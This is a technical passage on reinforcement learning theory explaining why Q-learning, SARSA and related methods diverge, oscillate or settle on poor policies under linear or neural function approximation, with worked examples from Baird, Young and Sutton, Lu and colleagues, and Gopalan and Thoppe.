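When the values swing, the solid value at state 6 can fall below the dotted one, and the system then no longer matches the first example. If the dotted values start low in the numerical example with γ = 0.99, the value of state 6 climbs to the same first peak as before, about 11,450. As it starts to fall, the maximum switches to the dotted value, which no shared weight amplifies. According to the averaged equations, all the values then shrink slowly towards zero instead of falling below it. With these probabilities, the values in the six-state version grow without limit only if they rise steadily, which requires γ above about 0.992. This agrees with an experiment in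 *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023), where the weights diverged with the same action probabilities, a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.995.

### One name for several problems

Researchers have tested new algorithms on the star ever since, but they often use the same name for different problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a six-state problem for Q-learning with uniformly sampled states, which blends the two versions above. Many other papers use seven states, usually with the estimates 2wᵢ + w₈ for the six outer states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the middle state.

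Adding a seventh state lowers the discount factor above which the estimates diverge. The six outer errors now move each outer estimate by 10 and the central one by 12. When all states are updated equally, the trace is 17γ − 15, so the estimates grow once γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88. At γ = 0.9, small updates therefore converge on the six-state star but diverge on the seven-state one.

The action probabilities matter just as much. *Gradient Q(σ, λ)* (2019) uses a behaviour policy that takes the dashed action (another name for the dotted action) with probability 6/7 and the solid action with probability 1/7, which again makes all states equally frequent. *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) uses 1/7 for the dashed action and 6/7 for the solid one. If its dashed action spread the agent evenly over the outer states, the central state would be visited 36 times as often as each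 outer state, and the threshold would rise from 0.88 to about 0.99. Both papers evaluate the fixed policy that always takes the solid action, so the target contains no maximum and the values can oscillate.

Even a small difference in the features can determine whether learning diverges. The formula printed in *Gradient Q(σ, λ)*, if applied to all seven states, gives the central state the value 2w₇ + w₈ instead of w₇ + 2w₈. The central estimate then moves by only 6 when the outer ones move by 10, and the averaged equations converge for every γ below 1. This is presumably a mistake in the formula, since the paper presents the problem as one on which TD learning diverges.

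Other papers change the problem on purpose. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) compares the speed and accuracy of two algorithms at γ = 0.8 because both converge at that value. *Regularized Q-learning* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2022) keeps the probabilities of the six-state version but uses seven states and lets the episode end with probability 1/100 at state 7. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (2025), both actions lead to state 7, and the weights stayed bounded.

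| Paper | States | Weights | Particulars | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* | 6 | 12 | γ = 0.8, with zero or random rewards | Learn the optimal values |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 14 | As many features as state–action pairs | Learn the optimal values |
| Lim and colleagues | 7 | 15 | Dashed 5/6, solid 1/6; episodes can end | Learn the optimal values |
| *Gradient Q(σ, λ)* | 7 | 8 | Dashed 6/7, solid 1/7; γ = 0.99 | Evaluate "always solid" |
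| *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning* | 7 | 8 | Dashed 1/7, solid 6/7 | Evaluate "always solid" |

A claim that a new method "converges on Baird's counterexample" therefore means little without the discount factor, the features and the behaviour policy. With six equally updated states and γ = 0.9, the unmodified method also converges if the step size is small.

### Does a greedy policy prevent it?

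An obvious objection to the star problem is that its data collection is unrealistic, because the behaviour policy never responds to what the agent learns. An agent that acted on its own estimates would take the solid action, arrive in state 6 and stay there, and every update there would shrink that state's value.

For the star itself, the objection is largely right. Suppose an agent on the six-state version follows an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 while the solid actions look best. It visits state 6 about 95 times as often as each outer state, and at γ = 0.99 a ratio of 18 is enough to prevent sustained growth. By the same calculation, the agent would have to act at random more than 43% of the time before growth could begin. (A fixed behaviour policy is perfectly realistic, however, if the program learns from a record of somebody else's decisions.)

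Greedy behaviour does not guarantee stable learning. Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, constructed cases where learning fails even though the policy remains greedy, or almost greedy, with respect to the current estimates. Their agent starts at position 0 on a line and makes two moves. Each move can be any distance *a* and incurs a penalty of *ka²*, where *k* is a positive constant. After the second move, the agent incurs a further penalty equal to the square of its final position. There is no discounting, and the best policy is to stay put.

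The critic, which is the learned value function that picks the moves, estimates the value of position *x* after the first and second moves as:

V₁(x) = −c₁x² + w₁x + w₃

V₂(x) = −c₂x² + w₂x + w₄

The constants *c₁* and *c₂* are fixed, and the program learns the four weights. The greedy first move is *w₁* / 2(*c₁* + *k*), so any error in *w₁* makes the agent move, and the policy changes smoothly with the weights. Finally, Fairbank and Alonso make *w₁* and *w₂* fixed linear combinations of two other weights, *p₁* and *p₂*, which the program learns instead.

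Their strongest results concern value-gradient learning, a family of methods that train the slope of the critic (how fast the value changes with position) instead of the value. For these methods, they could write the average change in *p₁* and *p₂* as a matrix times the two weights. With *c₁* = *c₂* = *k* = 0.01, the bootstrapped version has eigenvalues of 45 ± 45.22i. The positive real part means the weights spiral outwards however small the steps are. With other constants, the version without bootstrapping also diverges. In both cases the policy is exactly greedy, with no exploration.

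The system is unstable because the program learns *w₁* and *w₂* indirectly, through *p₁* and *p₂*. If it learned them directly, the matrix for the bootstrapped case would have a trace of −51.25 and a determinant of 50.25, and the weights would converge. The critic can represent the same functions either way, so the instability comes from the change of basis, much as in the star problem.

The evidence is weaker for TD and SARSA. The paper claims in its introduction to prove divergence for all the algorithms, but later concedes that the TD and SARSA cases were found only by experiment. The experiments used the constants from the value-gradient examples and a step size of one millionth. They also added a little Gaussian noise to the greedy moves, because without exploration the methods converged to a suboptimal policy. The paper defines the Q-function as the known reward for a move plus the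 critic's estimate for the position the move leads to, so SARSA makes the same updates as TD and the TD results also apply to it.

The outcome depended on the λ of TD(λ). With λ = 1, the weights grew over billions of iterations. With λ = 0, they moved away from the correct values and ended in a cycle, with the length of the weight vector remaining at about 0.01 or below. Fairbank and Alonso count this as divergence, but the weights stay bounded, so it is a failure to converge and not growth without limit. (A correction of 2015 adds that they had plotted the path of the cycle incorrectly.)

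The paper's experiments did not include Q-learning. The closest algorithm tested was SARSA with λ = 0, whose target differs from that of one-step Q-learning only through the added noise. Under a nearly greedy policy, it entered a bounded cycle on a problem whose constants had been chosen to destabilise a related algorithm.

The growth at λ = 1 occurs even though two of the three ingredients of the deadly triad are missing. The method uses complete observed rewards, so it doesn't bootstrap, and it learns from the same policy that it evaluates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the usual rule that any two of the three ingredients can be combined safely, and uses it to explain why a backgammon program that learned from its own play succeeded while learning on the star problem fails. The rule holds for the λ = 1 method when the policy is fixed, because the method is then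 ordinary regression. Under a greedy policy, however, each change in the weights also changes the program's moves, which changes the rewards it is trying to predict.

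## Oscillation and convergence to the worst policy in three small examples

An agent may never settle on a policy even if its weights stay bounded. Geoffrey Gordon described this problem in *Chattering in SARSA(λ)*, a 1996 internal report at Carnegie Mellon University. In his later article, he summarises the finding that SARSA can keep switching between policies with different value functions. This endless switching is called policy oscillation. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, add that the weights keep moving even if the step size decays. Off-policy data can't be the cause, because SARSA is an on-policy method.

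Perkins (2001) states in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* that a stable policy must be greedy with respect to its own action values, meaning that the agent would still choose it after learning those values. He constructed problems in which no policy meets this condition, so Q-learning and SARSA can't settle on any. In these problems the agent can't tell some states apart. An approximator that gives two states the same value creates a similar difficulty, even when the agent can observe which state it is in.

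Gordon proved that SARSA's weights stay in a bounded region, but Young and Sutton (2020) point out in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* that this gives little information about how well the agent behaves inside that region. They built three problems small enough to work through by hand. In one, learning always ends at the worse of the two available policies.

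### One choice and two paths

Every episode starts in state A, where the agent makes its only decision. Going left takes it through B and then D, and going right takes it through C and then E. The episode ends after either path, and there is no discounting. The agent uses a simple form of linear function approximation that stores three values for the five states: one for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D.

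The first step earns nothing in either direction. The left path then earns 0 in total and the right path earns 2, so going right is always better. The three problems differ only in when the rewards arrive:

| Problem | B to D | D to end | C to E | E to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Two resting points | +1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Worst-case | +1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

Young and Sutton begin with approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the policy and improving it. The evaluation step fits the stored values to the true values of the states, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it. The improvement step makes the policy greedy, so that it moves from A to whichever of B and C has the higher estimate.

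In the oscillating problem, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. Suppose the policy is to go left. The agent then visits only B and D, so the evaluation step sets the shared B/E value to 0 and the shared C/D value to 1. These values are correct for the visited states, but C now also has the value 1, which is higher than B's 0, so the policy switches to right. The agent then visits C and E, so the C/D value becomes 2 and the B/E value becomes 3. These values are also correct for the visited states, but B now has the value 3, which is higher than C's 2, so the policy switches back to left.

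Starting with a random policy doesn't avoid this. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, the best fit for each shared value is an average weighted by visits:

B/E value = 3ρ + 0(1 − ρ) = 3ρ

C/D value = 2ρ + 1(1 − ρ) = 1 + ρ

The next policy is now deterministic, going left if ρ is above 1/2 and right if ρ is below 1/2, and the switching begins.

In the problem with two resting points, B is worth 0, D is worth −1, C is worth 2 and E is worth −1. Evaluating "left" gives B the value 0 and C the value −1, so the policy keeps going left. Evaluating "right" gives C the value 2 and B the value −1, so the policy keeps going right. If the starting policy is random and goes right with probability ρ, the shared values of B and C are −ρ and 3ρ − 1, and the agent goes left if ρ is at most 1/4. An agent that starts by going right a fifth of the time therefore ends up earning 0 in every episode, while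 one that starts by going right half the time ends up earning 2.

In the worst-case problem, B is worth 0, D is worth −1, C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Evaluating "left" gives B the value 0 and C the value −1, so the agent stays on the left. Evaluating "right" gives B the value 3 and C the value 2, so the agent switches to the left. For any ρ, the shared values are 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C, so left appears better by exactly 1. After one round, every agent takes the inferior path, including an agent that started with the better policy.

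All three outcomes follow from which states the improvement step compares. When the agent has been going left, the estimate for C is D's value, so the choice between B and C in effect compares B with D. When it has been going right, the estimate for B is E's value, so the choice compares E with C. In both cases the agent compares two successive states on its current path, and their values differ by the reward between them. The agent therefore keeps its policy if the middle reward on that path is positive and abandons it if that reward is negative.

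The total rewards of the two paths don't affect this result. If the last reward on the right path in the worst-case problem were 1,000 instead of 3, the right path would earn 999 in total, and the agent would still go left. Young and Sutton therefore call the final policy arbitrarily suboptimal.

### An exact evaluation that favours the other policy

The approximator can express the better policy, so its crudeness doesn't explain the failure. The agent goes right whenever the C/D value is higher than the B/E value, and the approximator can store, for example, 1 for C/D and 0 for B/E. It can also evaluate the better policy exactly. In the worst-case problem, the values 2 for A, 2 for C/D and 3 for B/E are correct in every state that an agent going right visits.

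The values that evaluate "right" exactly also give B the value 3, which makes "left" the greedy choice. The better policy is therefore not greedy with respect to its own values, and fails Perkins's condition.

In the earlier examples of divergence, the features could represent the true value of every state. Here they can't, because B and E have different true values. The approximator can be exact only for the states on one path at a time.

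Sampling states as often as the current policy visits them doesn't help, although Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that it is enough for TD(0) to converge with linear features. The evaluation step already weights states by those frequencies, and its error at the visited states is zero. The improvement step then relies on the estimate for a state that the policy never visits. That estimate can be inaccurate because the evaluation step gives the state no weight.

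A bound on the error in every state would guarantee performance, but as Young and Sutton note, most practical algorithms don't provide such a bound. They also suggest that training on a fixed distribution of states might reduce the problem, although the behaviour policy could limit the agent's performance. In the worst-case problem, no fixed mixture of the two paths would be enough, because the learned values favour left for every ρ.

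### The failure without bootstrapping

All of these calculations used the true values of the states, with no bootstrapping, sampling noise or step size. Waiting for the complete rewards therefore doesn't remove this failure, although it does remove the divergence in the two-state example with a single weight.

The agent still has to judge an action by the estimated value of the state it leads to. If it instead kept a separate value for each action at A, trained those two values on the complete rewards of each episode, and explored occasionally, it would learn 0 for left and 2 for right, and go right in all three problems. Complete rewards help here only if the agent uses them to judge the actions at A directly, not just to fit the values of the states that follow. The problem could return if the features made these two actions share weights with other actions.

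Bootstrapping doesn't prevent these failures either. Young and Sutton prove that approximate value iteration, which fits bootstrapped targets instead of the true values, has the same fixed points as approximate policy iteration if the features are linear and, for each deterministic policy, exactly one set of weights gives the correct values on the states that policy visits. Their three problems meet these conditions, so under approximate value iteration the oscillating problem has no fixed point, the next has two, and the worst-case problem has only one, at the inferior policy.

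In the oscillating problem, bootstrapping also makes the values drift. Suppose the B/E value is 0 and the C/D value is 1, as they are after a full evaluation of "left". Direct calculation gives the following rounds of value iteration:

| Policy followed in the round | B/E value | C/D value | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | −1 | Left |
| Left | −2 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | −3 | Left |
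| Left | −4 | 1 | Right |

The lower of the two values falls by 1 in every round. D shares its estimate with C, so the target for B is −1 plus the estimate for C. E shares its estimate with B, so the target for C is −1 plus the estimate for B. The targets are therefore the same as they would be on an endless path with a reward of −1 per step, although every real episode ends after three steps. With a discount factor γ below 1, the decline would stop at −1/(1 − γ), but the policy would keep switching.

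Policy-gradient methods avoid these failures because they don't choose actions from estimated values. REINFORCE, one such method, uses complete episodes to estimate which direction of change would raise the policy's expected reward, then changes the policy in that direction. It can get stuck at a local optimum, but Young and Sutton point out that the best representable policy is always a stationary point. They still see good reasons to use learned values, mainly because estimates from complete episodes vary greatly between episodes.

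### Gradual learning on the same problems

Policy iteration changes the whole policy at once. Smaller changes might let the values and the policy adapt to each other, and Young and Sutton tested this with Q-learning and two actor-critic methods. An actor-critic method stores its policy separately from its value estimates, called the critic, and gradually raises the probability of actions with high estimates. One of the two methods trained its critic on complete observed rewards, and the other used TD(0).

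Each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem, with a step size of 0.05 and random initial values. Q-learning explored with ε = 0.05. It kept two action values for A, two shared by B and E, and two shared by C and D.

| Problem | Q-learning | Critic trained on complete rewards | Critic trained with TD(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Values and policy oscillate | Settles on a random mixture of left and right | Settles on a random mixture of left and right |
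| Two resting points | Two distinct outcomes | Two distinct outcomes | Two distinct outcomes, but some runs seem to reach neither |
| Worst-case | Inferior policy | Inferior policy | Inferior policy |

The actor-critic methods stop oscillating because their policies change smoothly and can settle at an intermediate policy. In the oscillating problem, a critic trained on complete rewards rates B and C equally when ρ is 1/2, since 3ρ and 1 + ρ are then both 1.5. The policy then stops changing, and the agent earns an average of 1 per episode, half the maximum. For a TD(0) critic, a similar calculation gives a balance point at ρ ≈ 0.29 and an average reward of about 0.59.

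Brouwer's fixed-point theorem explains why such a resting point exists. Any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and a smoothly changing policy makes the learning step continuous. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good policy. The worst-case problem already had a resting point, and the smooth methods converged to the inferior policy just as Q-learning did.

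On the worst-case problem, Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, but then its average reward suddenly dropped. Continued exploration didn't restore the better policy. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, an agent that prefers left still goes right in one episode out of 40 and earns 2 each time. Yet by direct calculation, its estimate for going right settles near −1 and its estimate for going left near 0.08.

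The estimate stays low because the Q-learning target for going right is the C/D value, not the total reward of the episode. In 39 episodes out of 40, the agent updates that value in state D, where a reward of −1 follows, so the rare visits to C hardly change it.

### Neural networks with two or four hidden units

A neural network might avoid the problem, because no one specifies in advance which states must share a value. To test this, Young and Sutton trained DQN agents on versions of the three problems in which every state has its own input. State A always has the same input. Each other state corresponds to an interval on a line, and the network receives a random point from that interval at each visit.

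The network had one hidden layer of sigmoid units, each of which acts roughly like a step between a low and a high output. Two such units can divide the line into three parts, which is enough to evaluate the three states on one path exactly, but not all five states. Young and Sutton ordered the intervals so that a network fitting the right path has to give B the same value as E, and one fitting the left path has to give C the same value as D. They also added a reward of −1 after the first step so that the network would have to separate A from the state that follows it.

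Young and Sutton again ran each condition 30 times, with ε raised to 0.1. The agents learned from random batches of 32 stored transitions. Young and Sutton chose the step size that worked best after 500,000 episodes for a network with four hidden units on the worst-case problem, and used it everywhere else.

With four hidden units, the agents reached good performance on all three problems, although they learned very slowly on the worst-case one. With two, they behaved much as the hand calculations suggest, with one exception:

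- On the oscillating problem, the values of the two actions converged to almost the same number. The policy kept switching and the average reward fell.
- On the problem with two resting points, many runs first approached the values of the inferior policy, but all 30 eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton don't know whether DQN can generally escape in this way or whether their particular set-up allowed it.
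- On the worst-case problem, 7 of the 30 runs ended in oscillation and the others settled on the inferior policy.

Oscillation was therefore the better outcome on the worst-case problem, since an oscillating agent at least goes right some of the time.

The networks with two units used a step size chosen for networks with four, which may have hurt their performance somewhat. But poor tuning alone wouldn't explain why the results differed between the problems in roughly the predicted way. Young and Sutton acknowledge that networks are rarely too small in this sense on popular benchmarks. An Atari game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a network with a million parameters takes up about 4,000. They expect agents to face worlds much larger than their networks as applications become more ambitious. They add that even a large network may show similar effects, because training never makes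 its evaluation fully accurate. Their experiments don't test that claim, since the larger network did well.

### Delusional bias

Bootstrapping introduces a further error when the approximator limits which policies the agent can follow. The Q-learning target is computed as if the agent will take the highest-valued action at the next state. When states share weights, there may be no greedy policy that takes both that action and the one that led to the state. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this error delusional bias. It occurs whenever an updated value depends on a combination of actions that no greedy policy in the available class can take.

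Their smallest example of divergence has two states, two actions and a single weight *w*. One action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, from wherever the agent is, and all rewards are zero. Apart from a common scaling factor, the action values are:

| | Go to state 1 | Go to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | slightly more than *w* | *w* |
| From state 2 | *w* | 3*w* |

The greedy policy stays in its current state if *w* is positive and always switches if *w* is negative. No value of *w* makes the agent move from state 1 to state 2 and then stay there, but the Q-learning target is calculated as if the agent would do this. When the agent explores and moves from state 1 to state 2, the target is γ × 3*w* and the prediction is *w*. The error is (3γ − 1)*w*, so the update increases a positive weight if γ is above 1/3.

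The other three transitions reduce *w*, but only slightly when γ is close to 1. If the agent takes the non-greedy action one time in ten, *w* grows on average when γ is above about 0.979. Nearly greedy behaviour therefore doesn't prevent the growth at γ = 0.99, unlike in Baird's star problem. A policy that moves from state 1 to state 2 would have to move back again, so a consistent target would be γ*w*. This is below the prediction, so the weight would shrink. Lu and colleagues report that correcting the delusion restores convergence.

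Delusion can also make Q-learning converge to a worse policy than necessary. In another example, an agent starts in the first of four states and can continue to the next state or stop. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 and, with probability 0.1, sends the agent to the fourth state instead of ending the episode. Continuing from the fourth state earns 2 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting.

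The best policy would continue from every state and collect 2. The approximator cannot represent it, because the first weight, *θ₁*, would have to be positive for the agent to continue from the second state and negative for it to continue from the third. The best policy it can represent stops in the first state and continues from the fourth, for an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning with ε = 0.5 doesn't find that policy. The estimated value of continuing is 0.8*θ₁* in the second state and −*θ₁* in the third. When *θ₁* is negative, the third state has a positive estimated value, so the update for the second state increases *θ₁* to raise 0.8*θ₁*. But increasing *θ₁* also lowers the third state's estimated value, on which the update was based. The weights settle at a compromise of about −0.235 and 0.279.

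At that point the agent estimates 0.279 for stopping in the fourth state and 0.235 for continuing, although the true reward for continuing is 2. It therefore stops and earns 0.3 in expectation. Q-learning converges to the best representable policy if it leaves out the target that combines continuing from both the second and the third state.

Lu and colleagues also describe a discounting paradox, in which an agent earns less when its training takes future rewards into account. In one example, the approximator can express only two policies, always taking the first action or always taking the second. The first policy earns 1.9 in total and the second earns 2. Taking the first action once and then switching to the second would earn 2.1, but the approximator can't express that plan. With a discount factor of 1, Q-learning gives the first action credit for the plan and ends up always taking the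 first action. With a discount factor of 0, it uses only the immediate reward and finds the better policy. In a variant of the example, the loss from using the correct discount factor can be made arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable reward.

Their remedy is to store each value with the set of weights for which the actions behind that value are greedy, which they call an information set. An update combines a reward with a future value only if some choice of weights makes all the actions involved greedy. It also keeps alternative values in case later updates rule out the current best one. The agent then picks the information set with the highest value at the starting state and follows a policy from that set.

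If the program stores the values in a table and the approximator restricts only the policies, this method converges to the best policy in the class. The sampled version, which Lu and colleagues call policy-class Q-learning, also needs the usual conditions on visits and step sizes to converge. When they tried it on the four-state problem with a separate linear approximator for each information set, it found the best representable policy, with weights close to those that fit that policy exactly.

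The difference was also large in their grid-world experiments. An agent started in one corner of a grid and could earn rewards of 1, 2 or 10 in the other three. Lu and colleagues gave it random features, four for a 4 × 4 grid and five for a 5 × 5 grid. Ordinary Q-learning and value iteration produced policies worth nothing in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. The corrected methods came close to the best possible reward with the same features. Random features describe a grid unusually poorly, so these results don't indicate how common the problem is elsewhere, which Lu and colleagues leave open.

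The correction requires a lot of computation. One round of the value-iteration version takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the exponent in the worst-case bound grows with the richness of the policy class and can exceed 100 with 50 linear features. The actual number of information sets may be much smaller than the bound allows, but the program also has to check repeatedly whether a set of actions is compatible. This check is tractable for linear approximators but NP-hard for deep networks.

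Lu and colleagues therefore suggest approximations that need less computation, such as keeping only the most promising information sets or making the targets consistent within each training batch. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) develops both ideas for deep Q-learning. It penalises targets that are inconsistent with the policies the network can represent, and searches over several networks trained on different assumptions about future actions.

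Consistent targets alone would not solve Young and Sutton's worst-case problem. Only the action at A matters there, and the agent can represent both choices, so no target is based on an impossible combination of actions. An agent that has been going left will still underestimate the right path as long as C and D share one value.

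## Why the greedy policy keeps switching

SARSA's weights move towards a resting point that changes whenever the greedy policy changes. Q-learning often behaves the same way, but it can also diverge. The positions of the resting points determine whether an agent with bounded weights settles on a good policy, settles on a bad one or keeps switching.

### Greedy regions and their landmarks

The greedy region of a policy is the set of weights for which that policy is greedy. With linear features and finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many regions. Each is a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the greedy policy unchanged. On a boundary between two regions, at least two actions have equal estimates.

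Gopalan and Thoppe analyse a version of Q-learning and SARSA that samples states in the long-run proportions of the current ε-greedy policy. Inside one region these proportions are fixed, and the average update is linear in the weights:

average change in w = α (c − Aw)

The vector *c* is the average of rφ(s, a), where *r* is the reward and φ(s, a) is the feature vector. The matrix *A* is the average of φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′))ᵀ, where *a′* is the next action in the target. If *A* is positive definite, meaning w · Aw > 0 for every nonzero *w*, the average update moves the weights towards the point where Aw = c. Gopalan and Thoppe call this point the region's landmark.

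In each region of weight space where the greedy policy stays the same, the updates pull the weights towards a particular point, which may lie outside the region. If the point is inside, the weights can settle there. Otherwise they move towards it until they cross into another region, where the greedy policy is different and the updates pull them towards a different point.

The problem on which Gopalan and Thoppe ran their linear DQN three times shows both cases. It has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05:

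| State | Action | Reward | Chance of moving to state 1 | Chance of moving to state 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.031 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 1.919 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.785 | 0.124 | 0.876 | 2.581 | −0.659 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.282 | 0.786 | 0.214 | 1.912 | 1.679 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.418 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 1.560 | −0.168 |

The first feature is Q∗, so the weights (1, 0) represent the optimal values exactly. The best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2.

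Two lines through the origin divide the plane of weights into four wedges, one for each policy. In state 1 the agent prefers action 1 when 0.771w₂ is greater than 0.662w₁. In state 2 it prefers action 1 when 0.352w₁ + 1.847w₂ is positive. Direct calculation gives the landmarks for Q-learning and the true values of the four policies without exploration:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | True value of state 1 | True value of state 2 | Landmark | Policy greedy at the landmark |
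|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.91 | (1, 0) | The same policy |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | The same policy |
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | Action 1, then action 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | Action 1 in both states |

The agent can get stuck on the policy that always takes action 2, because that policy's landmark lies in its own region. At that landmark, the agent estimates the value in state 2 as 0.46 for action 2 and −0.56 for action 1. The true values, if it keeps taking action 2 afterwards, are −0.55 for action 2 and −0.11 for action 1, so action 1 is better. The agent tries action 1 on only one visit in 40, and those few updates hardly affect the fit.

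### Two regions that push towards each other

The two policies that take action 1 in state 1 have neighbouring regions, and each policy's landmark lies in the other's region. Weights that start in either region may therefore reach the boundary between them. Once they cross it, the updates move them towards the other landmark, back across the boundary. With small steps, the weights zigzag along the boundary until they reach about (−1.07, 0.20), where the two policies' average updates point in exactly opposite directions. The weights stay there, while the greedy policy keeps switching.

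At this point the pull out of the "always action 1" region is about 8.5 times as strong as the pull back into it, so the weights spend only about a tenth of the time there. The agent follows the worst of the four policies for the other nine tenths, and "always action 1" is the second worst.

Based on its estimates, the agent has no reason to leave. In state 2, the estimates are −1.70 for both actions. In state 1, they are −2.03 for action 1 and −2.89 for action 2, although action 2 is far better. The first weight is now negative, which reverses the ranking of the actions by the feature that contains the optimal values.

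An ordinary differential equation can't describe weights that stay on such a boundary. Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate this with a single weight that moves down at speed 1 when it is positive and up at speed 1 otherwise. With shrinking steps, the weight approaches zero. But the equation has no solution that starts at zero, because the weight's velocity there is +1, so it can't stay, and as soon as it becomes positive it has to move down.

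A differential inclusion replaces the equation's single direction at each point with a set of allowed directions. Inside a region, the set contains only the average update. On a boundary, it contains the average updates of all the adjoining regions and every weighted average of them. For the single weight, the allowed speeds at zero run from −1 to +1, a range that includes 0, so the weight can rest there. The point (−1.07, 0.20) is also a resting place, because weighting the two opposing updates by about 0.1 and 0.9 gives zero.

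Their main theorem connects the inclusion to the algorithm. It assumes that every ε-greedy policy visits all states in fixed long-run proportions, the features are linearly independent, the rewards are bounded, and the step sizes meet the usual two conditions. If *A* is also positive definite in every region, then with probability 1 the weights stay bounded and approach a set in which a solution of the inclusion can remain forever. This set may be a single point or something larger, such as a cycle, and can differ between runs.

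For SARSA, the condition on *A* follows from the assumption about long-run proportions, but Q-learning's off-policy target can violate it, as in the one-weight example of delusional bias at γ = 0.99. When the condition fails, the theorem describes only runs in which the weights stay bounded. In the problem above, direct calculation shows that all four matrices are positive definite.

### Three runs and four resting points

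For this problem, Gopalan and Thoppe find four possible resting points, though they don't formally prove that there are no others. The weights can stay permanently at three of them: the optimal landmark, the landmark of "always action 2", and the point where the policy keeps switching. The fourth is on a boundary where the updates on each side push the weights away from it, so random variation eventually moves them off.

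The three DQN runs described earlier ended in these three stable ways. Each run stored only its last 10 transitions, learned from batches of 8, refreshed its target network every 8 steps, and used a step size of 2/*n* at step *n*. All three started in the optimal policy's region, but two left it, presumably because this step size made the early updates very large.

The theorem doesn't exactly cover these runs, because it assumes fresh samples from the current policy's long-run distribution and no target network. Gopalan and Thoppe regard this setup as an idealised version of learning from stored transitions. Zhang and colleagues object that such samples are hard to obtain when the policy changes at every step. The idealisation still predicts all three outcomes, and it explains why more data wouldn't have helped the two failed runs, which had each reached a stable point.

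In another of Gopalan and Thoppe's problems, learning always ends with the worst policy. This problem also has two states, two actions and two features, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1. From every starting point, the weights enter the same region and converge to its landmark, so the greedy policy eventually stops switching. By direct calculation, the landmark is about (−2.05, −2.75). The policy there is worth −4.36 from state 1 and −1.86 from state 2, while the best policy is worth −0.34 and 0.72. The features can represent the best policy, which is greedy at the weights (−0.14, −1), for example. But its region is a narrow wedge, and the average updates move the weights out of it.

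Q-learning and SARSA can behave differently even with the same environment and features, because their different targets lead to different landmarks. In a third problem, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.3, Q-learning moves towards a landmark and settles on one policy, while SARSA moves to a boundary and keeps switching. On-policy learning keeps the weights from diverging, but it can cause an oscillation that Q-learning avoids.

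### Why a table has no such traps for Q-learning

Tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration converges, even though it also has greedy regions and its average update jumps at their boundaries. Gopalan and Thoppe show that the largest error in the table shrinks along every solution of the algorithm's differential inclusion. This holds in every region and for any mixture of directions the values follow on a boundary. No resting point other than Q∗ can exist, because the largest error would stop shrinking there.

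They also trace the jump to the way the agent collects data. If the behaviour policy were fixed, Q-learning's average update would be continuous, because the maximum in the target doesn't jump when one action overtakes another. A fixed behaviour policy would therefore prevent this kind of boundary trap, but not divergence, as Baird's star shows.

A table alone isn't always enough to stop the switching if the algorithm uses complete returns. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) study an agent that keeps a table and updates the first state and action of each episode with the observed return. If a table holds a policy's exact values, that policy is greedy with respect to the table only if it is optimal. A suboptimal policy's exact values therefore lie outside its region, the set of tables for which it is greedy, so the agent can't settle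 inside that region.

Oliviers and Vinnicombe report experiments in which the algorithm still converges to suboptimal values, which can even lie on the boundary of the optimal policy's region. They say that this can happen if the algorithm updates the greedy actions much less often than the others. They prove that it does not happen if the algorithm updates all the actions within each state equally often, even if it updates some states much more often than others.

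### Oscillation, chattering and the cost of switching

The division into regions predates the differential inclusion. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes it to earlier textbooks, which call it the greedy partition. He uses it to distinguish two kinds of endless switching in approximate policy iteration.

If the agent fully evaluates each policy before changing it, the weights jump from one policy's solution to the next. Both the weights and the policy cycle if the weights learned for policy 1 make policy 2 greedy and the weights learned for policy 2 make policy 1 greedy. If the agent instead changes its policy after only a few updates, as SARSA does, the weights may converge to a boundary between the regions where different policies are greedy, while the policy keeps switching. Bertsekas calls this chattering.

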